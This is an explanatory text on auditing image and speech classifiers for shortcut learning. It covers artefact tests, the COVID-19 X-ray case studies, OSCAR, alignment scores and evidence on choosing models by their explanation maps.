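Suppose a classifier answers "horse" when its evidence adds up to more than 5, and a horse contributes 6, a source tag 4 and a meadow 2. A tagged horse in a stable scores 10. Removing the tag lowers the score to 6, so the answer is still "horse", and an auditor who recorded only the answers would see no effect. Adding the tag to a picture of a car in a meadow raises the score from 2 to 6, so the classifier wrongly answers "horse". An auditor should therefore record scores as well as answers, and try both removing the artefact, to test whether the classifier needs it for the answers it already gives, and adding it to pictures of other classes, to test whether it can produce the answer without the object.

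Every edit leaves traces that may themselves change the score. Cutting out a tag may leave a grey rectangle, and if the training data contained no grey rectangles, the score may fall because the image is now unlike that data. Filling the hole with the surrounding texture helps, but the fill may be blurred. The usual safeguard is to make the same edit elsewhere in the image, where there is no artefact. If removing the tag lowers the score by 4 and removing an equal patch elsewhere lowers it by 3.5, the tag itself accounts for very little of the drop. The control patch should also match the artefact in brightness and contrast, since a white letter may affect the network's output more than a patch of even grey.

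Edits can also make an artefact look harmless. A classifier trained on images where the tag appears only in the lower left corner may not respond to one pasted in the upper right. The auditor should therefore paste in a real tag copied from the data, at its usual size and position.

Swapping a suspected artefact between images avoids the hole that removing it would leave. If two hospitals' X-rays carry different markers, the auditor can swap the markers between a positive X-ray from one hospital and a negative X-ray from the other. Both images still have a marker, and if the classifier relies on it, their scores should move in opposite directions.

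An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular artefact can cover the region the classifier is meant to use. If the classifier still reports a tumour when the tissue is covered, it must be getting enough information from elsewhere in the picture. This does not show that it used that information when the tissue was visible, because a picture can contain two clues that are each enough for the classification.

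Balanced test sets and test data from another source both use unedited pictures. A drop in accuracy on a balanced set suggests that the classifier relies on the artefact, but someone has to label which pictures contain it. Data from another source need no such labels, but they differ from the original data in many ways, so a drop may have several causes. A good result may only mean that both sources share the artefact.

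### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the addition test into a number. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the model assigns to picture $x$, $c$ for the artefact, $j$ for the class that the artefact accompanies in the training data, and $T_c(x)$ for the picture with the artefact added. For pictures that lack the artefact, the spurious score is

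$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f)=P\big(f(T_c(x))=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

This is the share of pictures that the model assigns to class $j$ once the artefact is added, among those it did not assign to $j$ before. The share is based on the model's original prediction rather than the true label, because a picture already assigned to $j$ cannot move there.

For example, an auditor takes 200 untagged pictures that a classifier does not call "horse". Adding the tag changes the classifier's answer to "horse" for 172 of them, a score of 0.86 (172/200). A neutral patch of the same size in the same corner changes the answer to "horse" for only 6 (0.03), so covering the corner explains almost none of the effect. If the patch had changed 150, the same 0.86 would have been weak evidence that the tag itself matters. With 200 pictures, the 95% margin of error on the 0.86 is about ±5 percentage points.

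Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and artefact they tried. They chose these limits to sort models for an experiment, so the limits don't show what score is acceptable in use, and many real classifiers will probably fall between them. To confirm a suspected visible artefact with a map, they also advise computing the map on a picture that contains the artefact, for the class the artefact accompanies.

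The score counts only the pictures whose predicted class changes. An artefact can greatly raise the predicted probability of a class for every picture without changing any predicted class, and the score would then be zero. The average change in log odds is therefore worth reporting as well. The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, about 4.6 at 99% and about −4.6 at 1%.

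### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that recognised COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 92% to 98% accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt networks of this kind and audited them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

Their first dataset imitated the ones in common use. The positive X-rays came from a public collection of 408 images, which volunteers had gathered from scientific articles and websites. The 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. The data contain no negative X-rays from the public collection and no positive ones from the hospital, so any difference between the two sources predicts the label perfectly. The researchers call this worst-case confounding. In an account published by the university's Allen School (2021), Janizek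 explained that a network can then learn to recognise the dataset, and that methods for weakening a spurious correlation do not work when the correlation is perfect.

The second dataset seemed safer because all its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain. However, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups covered different periods.

The networks trained on the first dataset reached an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the second dataset. Those trained on the second reached 0.995 on their own kind of data and 0.70 on the first. DeGrave and colleagues say half of the performance was lost, which is about right measured from 0.5, the AUROC for guessing. The drop from 0.992 to 0.76 removes 47% of the advantage over guessing, and the drop from 0.995 to 0.70 removes 60%, so choosing data from a single region had not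 helped.

A drop of this size could have causes other than artefacts. Large networks might generalise badly, but two simpler models showed the same gap. The positive X-rays from scientific articles might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, which were labelled from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

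The researchers made the maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here the negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. Other highlighted areas included arrows drawn on published images, the edges of the picture, the outline of the heart, and the diaphragm, which was the only highlighted region in one positive X-ray. Radiologists do not routinely use these areas to look for COVID-19.

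The researchers also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. The network changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders. Together, these changes were usually enough to make the classifiers assign the X-ray to its new class. How much the markers contributed remained unknown, because the lungs had changed as well.

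The researchers then edited single features by hand:

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.7% |
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | about one in a million → 49.8% |
| Negative X-ray has its shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | about 0.001% → 0.8% |

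A letter in the corner raised one patient's predicted risk from almost zero to about 50%. A spurious score computed from these pictures would still be zero, because none of them crosses the 50% threshold.

Both marker swaps moved the output towards 0, which could also happen if any odd-looking edit made the network less certain. The researchers therefore repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, no random patch lowered the positive X-ray's output as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's output more. The figure for the shoulders was also four in 1,000. The oddness of the edits is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although most random patches probably had less contrast than a white letter. Each p-value compares patches within one picture, so these tests show that the marker can matter a great deal, but a count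 over many patients would be needed to find out how often it does.

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing on outside data is not enough. Networks trained to predict a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, did well on outside data too. If either attribute is linked to COVID-19 in both the training data and the outside data, a classifier can use it in both, and its outside score will wrongly suggest that it detects disease. Patient position also differed between positives and negatives similarly in the two datasets. The remaining 0.76 may therefore be partly due to artefacts. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease, which is plausible, but they did not measure that share directly.

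### Classifiers that work with the lungs covered

Maguolo and Nanni (2020) had already found signs of this problem in April 2020 with a simpler intervention. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, they covered the centre of each X-ray in black, removing most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four public datasets the image came from. It distinguished the COVID-19 collection from each of the other three with an AUROC of at least 0.92. They also trained a network to separate covered COVID-19 images from covered images in two other datasets. When they tested it with negatives from a dataset not used in its training, the AUROC was 0.68 at best and in one case below 0.5.

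Because this network was trained on covered pictures, the experiment shows what information the data contain outside the lungs, but not what a network trained on whole X-rays would use. It is still a useful check before training a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* refines the idea with networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If a detector can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

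To test a finished classifier, the auditor has to train it on whole images and cover the lungs only during testing. Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024) did this with six networks in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*. All six were trained or fine-tuned on a small dataset whose positives and negatives came from different sources. As a control, they covered a random part of each image with a black box. They also tested the networks on three outside datasets, and the last column below gives the average result.

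| Network | Whole X-ray | Random box | Lungs covered | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.54 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.910 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.62 |
| Small network without pretraining | 0.840 | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.55 |
| DenseNet, pretrained on chest X-rays and private COVID-19 scans | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.614 | 0.79 |
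| DenseNet, pretrained on chest X-rays | 0.629 | 0.597 | 0.453 | 0.73 |

The first four networks still separated the classes fairly well with the lungs covered, but did poorly on outside data. The two pretrained on chest X-rays fell much closer to chance with the lungs covered and did best on outside data. DarkCovidNet came first on the ordinary test and last on outside data. The covering test separates the two groups but does not rank the networks within each group. Deep-COVID kept the highest score with the lungs covered, yet was the best of the first four on outside data.

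Haynes and colleagues show that features outside the lungs were sufficient for the ImageNet version of DenseNet once the lungs were removed from the images. This doesn't establish their inference that the network relied almost exclusively on those features, because it may have used both when both were available. The box used to remove the lungs can also reveal their size and position if it is fitted to them.

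The effect also appears outside COVID-19 detection. *Mask of truth* (2024) reports that networks trained on whole X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection that supplied DeGrave's negatives, did better on images without the clinically relevant region than on images showing only that region. Networks trained to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye behaved more as expected of an unbiased model.

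### Diagnosing from silence

The same test can be used on sound recordings. Researchers hope to detect conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease from the way people speak, and deleting the speech is the equivalent of covering the lungs. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports that an earlier study of a widely used Alzheimer's dataset reached nearly 100% accuracy from the silent passages alone.

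In September 2026 Jouaiti and Ma looked for similar effects in five other datasets. They trained and tested classifiers on full recordings, on the first second only, and on the passages where software had detected no speech. In the dataset for dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, 85% of the first seconds contained no detected speech. The stuttering dataset has no healthy speakers, so the classifier had to recognise where the recording was made. The scores below are weighted F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and reach 1 for a perfect classifier. They are for classifiers that used features computed by wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network.

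| Task | Speakers | First second | Silence only | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria (TORGO) | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Depression (DAIC-WOZ) | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Parkinson's disease (Neurovoz) | 112 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Parkinson's disease (MDVR-KCL) | 37 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Recording site (UCLASS) | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The recording-site result is the clearest, and it confirms that the room and equipment leave a trace that a classifier can pick up from silence. The dysarthria result is striking but rests on very few people, since about a fifth of the 15 speakers, or three, were kept for testing. The three equal scores for depression are weak evidence of an artefact, because none of the three versions learned much. Of the 275 participants, 209 were not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. In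 the smaller Parkinson's dataset, removing the speech did destroy the performance with these features.

Silence may also contain signs of illness. Dysarthria affects breathing, for instance, and a breath between two words would count as silence here.

In one case from the study, removing a suspected artefact did not fix the problem. On the dysarthria recordings, Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features, gave the most importance to loudness. Loudness depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker, so it could easily be an artefact. When Jouaiti and Ma gave all recordings the same average loudness, other features became the most important. The score went from 0.82 to 0.83 on full recordings and from 0.90 to 0.92 on silence. The first classifier may well have used loudness, but the data evidently contained other clues that worked just as well. An auditor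 who removes one artefact and retrains should therefore repeat the test with the speech deleted.

### Cues that people cannot see

Some artefacts cannot be cut out of an image because people cannot see them. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. If most of the patients with a disease in the training data are men, a network may use those features to diagnose the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a statistical test for such cases, called OSCAR.

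OSCAR compares three models. The test model is the one under audit. The balanced baseline, which serves as the control, learns the same task from data in which the attribute, here sex, is distributed about equally across the classes. The attribute model learns to predict sex from the same data. If the test model uses traces of sex, its maps should resemble the attribute model's maps more than the baseline's maps can explain.

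The software computes maps from all three models for the same test images and divides each map into regions, such as grid squares. It ranks the regions of each map from most to least important, then takes each region's median rank over all the images to get one list of ranks per model. Using ranks makes the models comparable even if one produces much larger scores than another.

The main measure is a partial correlation. With $T$ for the test model, $A$ for the attribute model and $B$ for the baseline, and $\rho$ for the correlation between two lists of ranks, it equals

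$$\rho_{TA\cdot B}=\frac{\rho_{TA}-\rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}$$

Suppose the test model and the attribute model correlate at 0.7. If each also correlates at 0.85 with the baseline, perhaps because all three ignore the background, their partial correlation controlling for the baseline is −0.08, so the baseline accounts for all of the original correlation. If each correlates at only 0.3 with the baseline, the partial correlation is 0.67.

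To check whether a correlation could be due to chance, OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled lists correlate as strongly. It also draws 10,000 new samples from the test images to obtain a confidence interval. The shuffling assumes that the regions are independent, but neighbouring regions can overlap in what they show. Most of the maps came from Grad-CAM, and in ResNet-50, one of the networks, the layer it uses has only 7 by 7 cells for images of this size. Neighbouring regions of the enlarged map therefore largely repeat each other, so the p-values are probably too small.

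Achara and colleagues trained test models on data in which the label correlated strongly with sex. In the face and X-ray data, each minority group had 25 of the 10,000 training images. With ResNet-50, the partial correlation was about 0.96 for blond hair in portraits, 0.91 for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the regions came from an anatomical atlas. With Inception v3, it was about 0.85 for the portraits and 0.79 for the X-rays. As they added minority images, worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, to about zero for the X-rays and below zero for the portraits.

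OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most to the correlation. In the portraits, these were mainly in the lower part of the face. In the X-rays, the contributions were spread across the image, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow.

A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can predict the attribute from a network's hidden values, but a network can contain information about an attribute without using it for the task. For ResNet-50 on portraits, the classifier could predict sex almost equally well from the test model and the baseline (AUROC 0.98 and 0.97), even though the baseline was far more accurate on its worst group.

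OSCAR measures only correlations, but the researchers also ran something close to an intervention. They weakened the network's hidden values in the regions that OSCAR linked to sex and strengthened those in the regions it linked to the task. For ResNet-50 on portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while the same adjustment in the wrong regions left it at 21.1% on average. This supports the claim that OSCAR had found the right regions. On X-rays, ResNet-50 improved only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and Inception v3 got slightly worse. There is therefore good evidence that OSCAR can locate a cue in faces, but people can see that cue anyway. The evidence is weak for X-rays, where they need the help. The researchers did not try the adjustment on brain scans.

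OSCAR can only test an attribute that someone has named in advance and labelled for every image. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the subject in each one. The team has to train two extra models and needs enough minority examples for a balanced training set. The researchers wanted 2,500 blond men for theirs but found only 1,374. A baseline balanced by source would have been impossible for DeGrave's first COVID-19 dataset, because neither source supplied both classes.

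## Choosing between models by what they rely on

Choosing between candidate models is seldom as easy as it was for the two horse classifiers. More often the candidates have almost the same accuracy and somewhat different maps, and the team has to decide how much the maps should count. An alignment score measures how much of an explanation map falls on the intended features, and the team can average it over many pictures.

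### Four alignment scores

Every alignment score needs a mask, an annotation that marks the pixels belonging to the intended features. It may be an outline drawn by an expert or just a box around the object. Let $M$ be the set of pixels in the mask and $R_i$ the score of pixel $i$. The simplest alignment score is the share of relevance inside the mask:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}|R_i|}{\sum_i|R_i|}$$

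If a map is spread evenly over the picture, the share of it inside the mask equals the mask's share of the area. A share of 35% is therefore only slightly more than an even map would give if the mask covers 30% of the picture, but seven times as much if the mask covers 5%.

Overlap, also called intersection over union, first reduces the map to a set $S$ of highlighted pixels:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|M\cap S|}{|M\cup S|}$$

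The result depends on where the user draws the line between highlighted and not highlighted. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) counted everything above half the maximum as highlighted for Grad-CAM, and everything more than one standard deviation above the mean for gradient maps. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) kept the same number of pixels as the mask contains, which makes different maps easier to compare.

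The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the mask, and reports the share of pictures where it does. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random pixel inside the mask scores higher than a random pixel outside it. Jia, Frank and colleagues chose this measure in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality* (2021) because it needs no threshold. Their masks covered the parts of photographs that experts had marked as kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer.

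Suppose one candidate is 94% accurate and another 93%, and the object fills 30% of a typical picture. Divide the picture into ten equal cells, three of them on the object, and write each cell's relevance as a percentage of the total:

| Model | Cells on the object | Other cells |
|---|---|---|
| 94% accurate | 20, 8, 7 | 14, 12, 11, 10, 9, 6, 3 |
| 93% accurate | 50, 25, 5 | 8, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 |

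The four scores for this picture, with the three highest cells counted as highlighted for the overlap, are:

| Score | Average for randomly arranged cells | 94% model | 93% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside the mask | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Overlap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Pointing game | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Three of the scores put the 94% model at or barely above chance. The pointing game gives it a perfect score because the highest cell in its map happens to lie on the object. Such luck averages out over many pictures, so the pointing game is useful only on a large set.

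Overlap has a different weakness: a map scores low if it highlights only part of the object. Suppose the mask covers a whole bird, which fills 30% of the picture, and the map highlights only the head, which fills 5%. Every highlighted pixel is on the bird, yet the overlap is 0.17, slightly lower than the score of about 0.18 for a random 30% of the pixels.

Chance is also too low a baseline. An auditor should compute the same score for an edge filter, as with the watermarked cats and dogs. If the filter puts 60% of its output on the object, a model's score of 60% is not evidence that the model relies on the object.

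No alignment score can detect an artefact inside the mask, such as the stain colour of the cells in a tumour image.

### Combining alignment with accuracy

Jia and colleagues combine the two in a weighted average:

$$\text{score}(f)=\alpha\cdot\text{accuracy}(f)+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{alignment}(f)$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and the share inside the mask as the alignment score, the 94% model gets 0.645 and the 93% model gets 0.865. The ranking flips only when

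$$0.01\,\alpha>0.45\,(1-\alpha)$$

which means $\alpha$ above about 0.978. At 0.97 the second model still wins, and at 0.98 the first does. If its share had been 75% instead of 35%, the ranking would already flip at 0.83.

The second model looks like a safe choice, but the formula that favours it can also favour a much less accurate model. At $\alpha=0.5$, a point of alignment counts as much as a point of accuracy. A third model with 80% accuracy and 95% of its relevance on the object would score 0.875 and beat both, even though it makes almost three times as many mistakes as the second. The formula gives no basis for deciding how much accuracy to give up for better alignment, and measuring alignment by overlap instead of share changes this trade-off even if $\alpha$ stays the same.

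The choice is more transparent if the team first decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose, then compares alignment only among the models within that limit. The limit is still a judgement, but the team can state it as a number of extra mistakes per thousand cases.

The limit should be at least as wide as the uncertainty in the accuracies. Suppose two models score 94% and 93% on a test set of 1,000 images, and only one of them is right on 50 of those images. The first model must be right on 30 of the 50 and the second on 20. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so the two scores should count as a tie here.

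### Evidence that explanations help people choose

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, one of the classic studies from 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, an attribution method that alters an input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

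Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. That is a large change, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the same pictures again without explanations, and some students may have taken the second round of questions as a hint. The students also judged a single model that depended almost entirely on one artefact, rather than choosing between two models.

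Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. They trained the first on the original posts, including names and header words that happened to differ between the groups, and the second on a cleaned version. The first scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% to 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% to 69.0%). In each version of the experiment, 100 people recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, saw which words each classifier had used and guessed which one would do better in the real world. With LIME explanations, 89% picked the right classifier when the posts were chosen to cover many of the important words, and 80% did when the posts were chosen at random.

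This is the best evidence for choosing models by their explanations, because test accuracy favoured the wrong model and outside data showed which one was better. But the case is a favourable one, since anyone can see that a header word has nothing to do with atheism. A bright patch on an X-ray is harder to judge because it has no label saying what it represents.

### Evidence from alignment scores

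Jia and colleagues asked whether accurate models also have better-placed maps. They trained seven networks on two datasets, the tree photographs and a collection of 200 kinds of bird, and computed maps with four attribution methods. Across the seven networks, accuracy and alignment correlated at between 0.52 and 0.75 for the birds and between 0.67 and 0.79 for the trees. They call this strong, but with only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and just one of the eight does. (They also found positive correlations over the course of training. That is less surprising, because almost everything about a network improves as it moves away from random weights.)

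They then used the combined score to select a model. They randomly split the 534 tree images into 20% for training, 10% for validation and 70% for testing. They trained each network for 50 rounds and used the validation images to pick one of the 50 versions. They repeated this ten times, and the table shows the average test accuracy of the selected versions.

| Network | Accuracy only (α = 1) | Mostly accuracy (α = 0.7) | Alignment only (α = 0) |
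|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.18% | 82.06% | 79.95% |
| DenseNet | 82.42% | 83.24% | 81.37% |
| Inception-V3 | 82.20% | 82.50% | 76.87% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.72% | 82.99% | 83.08% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.43% | 83.49% | 82.64% |
| SqueezeNet | 82.01% | 81.43% | 77.28% |
| VGG-11 | 84.42% | 84.42% | 83.71% |

At a weight of 0.7, the average gain is a quarter of a point. Even with the best weight for each network, chosen after seeing the test results, no network gains a full point, and SqueezeNet gains nothing. Selecting by alignment alone lowered Inception-V3's score by more than five points.

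Alignment might plausibly help a little here because many of the 50 versions must have tied on validation accuracy. The validation set has only about 53 images (10% of 534), so each image accounts for almost two points of accuracy, and any additional information could help to separate the versions. But another result makes even the small gain doubtful. For AlexNet, annotating 10% of the validation images, or roughly five, worked about as well as annotating all of them. Selecting by alignment alone did better with those few masks (82.3%) than with the full set (79.9%), which looks more like noise than a benefit of masks.

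The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so if an artefact had accompanied the trees, models would have scored better by using it. The experiment therefore measures whether alignment predicts ordinary accuracy, but an auditor needs to know whether it predicts accuracy when an artefact stops helping.

Bang and colleagues tested that more directly. They trained two digit classifiers on images with a small coloured square in the corner. The square's colour indicated the digit in one classifier's training images and was random in the other's. Both classifiers were more than 98% accurate on test images where the colour indicated the digit. In the pointing game, with the digit as the mask, the classifier trained on random colours scored 69.9% and the other scored 4.8%. When the test colours were random, the lower-scoring classifier's accuracy fell to 46.1%. Alignment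 clearly identified the better model, and using it didn't require anyone to suspect the square.

The second test used celebrity portraits. In the biased training data, almost everyone with black hair was smiling and almost no one with blond hair was. A classifier trained on these data scored 93.6% on similarly biased test images, slightly more than the 91.8% of a classifier trained on balanced data. With the mouth as the mask, the balanced classifier again showed better alignment, scoring 26.3% in the pointing game against 0% for the biased one.

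The third experiment shows how fragile that inference is. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the balanced classifier and measured how often the highest-scoring point fell on each part of the face:

| Copy | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

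Copy B's maps almost never pointed to the mouth, just like the biased classifier's. A team that used the mouth as its mask would therefore have rejected Copy B too, although it had learned from balanced data and its maps almost never pointed to the hair. A smile also changes the cheeks and the skin around the nose, so a mask covering only the mouth was too narrow. Bang and colleagues conclude from such differences that a team expecting people to wear face masks might prefer a copy that does not rely on the mouth. That seems sensible, though Grad-CAM is coarse and the nose is next to the mouth, so some of the difference between the copies may be a shift of only one cell in the map.

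The copies differed only by chance, yet their mouth scores ranged from 0.2% to 84.0%. A team that compares one trained copy of each candidate could therefore easily mistake a chance difference in training for an effect of the design.

Asking people yes-or-no questions about the maps takes less work than drawing masks. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) did this with 5,893 online participants in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*. For birds, they asked whether the highlight was mainly on the bird. For portraits, they showed only the highlighted part of the face and asked whether the participant could tell if the person was smiling. The share of "yes" answers could serve as an alignment score, and the second question would not lower a model's score for using the cheeks. Lee and colleagues collected the answers to retrain models, so their study does not show how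 well such a score would work for model selection.

### Better maps without better generalisation

Viviano and colleagues came to doubt their initial assumption that a model whose maps fall on the right anatomy will generalise better. They built two X-ray tasks, each with a known spurious correlation. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one of two hospital collections. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test data reversed both correlations.

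The table compares ordinary training with five methods that use masks to steer the network towards the right region. One method shuffles the pixels outside the mask during training. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's hidden values for the full and the masked picture, and the adversarial method trains a second network to tell those values apart. GradMask and RRR penalise gradients outside the mask. The results are averages over ten training runs, with the overlap computed from integrated gradients.

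| Training method | Enlarged heart, AUROC | Overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, the method with the best AUROC had the lowest overlap. A team that selected by overlap would have chosen one of the two methods with an overlap of 0.08, whose AUROCs were 0.56 and 0.49, over the method with an AUROC of 0.68. Overlap and AUROC disagreed less on enlarged hearts, where the three methods that improved on ordinary training also had higher overlap. But the method with by far the highest overlap ranked only third by AUROC, and Viviano and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two measures across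 individual training runs.

The result has limits, several of which the paper states. The datasets were small and the shifts extreme. The mask for the enlarged hearts was a circle that excluded only the edges of the picture, so a high overlap did not show that the network relied on the heart. A network could also use traces of the hospital inside the circle.

Another problem is that most of the methods were designed to keep the network from using anything outside the mask, and two of them worked directly on the gradients. Training a model towards a measure makes the measure less informative about that model. For models with ordinary training, overlap was higher without the spurious correlation, as expected, at 0.42 instead of 0.33 for hearts and 0.10 instead of 0.05 for pneumonia. AUROC also rose, to 0.93 for hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. The test images differed too, so this comparison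 is only suggestive. Alignment scores deserve the most suspicion when the developers have used maps or masks in training.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, evaluated explanations by testing people rather than by computing scores. They trained one network to detect buses and trains, and a second on wrongly labelled data, so that it mostly detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants with some experience of machine learning studied 32 examples of both networks' predictions. They then answered 15 questions about which network to deploy in a given situation or which was more likely to be right about a given picture. Im and colleagues recruited 43 people, excluded one, and divided the rest among seven conditions, leaving six in each.

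| Maps shown | While studying examples | While studying and answering |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Artificial maps that give the answer away | 72.2% | 75.6% |

Without maps, participants got 67.8% right. None of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest to significance was a drop in accuracy among participants who could see SmoothGrad maps while answering. The last row is the most striking, because Im and colleagues drew those maps by simple rules so that the difference between the two networks' maps always indicated the right answer. Participants who saw them described the false alarms on cars more often (42%, against 17% without maps), but did not choose significantly better.

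With six people per condition, the study could easily have missed a benefit of ten points. The published margins of error are about 9 to 10 points, roughly what 90 independent answers would give. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The participants without maps had also seen 32 examples of each network's successes and failures, which are often more informative than a map. People in the newsgroup study saw words that themselves identified the artefact, whereas people in this study had to work out what the highlighted areas meant. So the two studies don't contradict each other, but this one is closer to what an image auditor does.

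### Choosing a pretrained model

Many teams choose a pretrained model first and train only a small classifier on top of it. The choice of pretrained model can matter more than any later choice, because every classifier built on it receives the same features.

General reputation is a poor guide. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), examined models trained in several ways, including adversarial training, which exposes a network to small changes designed to fool it. People often call the resulting models robust. The researchers added random noise to either the object or the background and measured accuracy in both cases. With $a_{bg}$ for accuracy under background noise, $a_{fg}$ for accuracy under noise on the object, and $\bar a$ for the mean of the two, they defined

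$$\text{relative foreground sensitivity}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

A model with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise gets 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. A model that loses more accuracy under background noise than under object noise gets a negative value.

All the models scored above 90% on clean images of ten kinds of object. The adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity, well below that of ordinary ResNets. They were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the background with grey. Robustness to tiny malicious changes evidently does not mean that a model relies on the object. The noise and grey-background tests both use images unlike the training data, so neither measures reliance perfectly, but their results agree here.

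Alignment scores would not have revealed the problem, because the average overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the objects was similar for all the models, despite the large differences under noise. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that maps may not show everything a model is sensitive to.

Comparing models with different designs is harder still. Bang and colleagues scored 195 ImageNet models and found that transformers got lower alignment scores than convolutional networks, partly because transformers' gradient maps break up into rectangular patches. Scores also depended on the attribution method, with overlaps of 0 to 0.2 for gradients and 0.1 to 0.6 for Grad-CAM. The choice of metric mattered much less, since overlap and the pointing game ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.90). Alignment on ImageNet did not predict how well a model's features transferred to a second dataset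 of small photographs when the new classifier was trained on one example per class.

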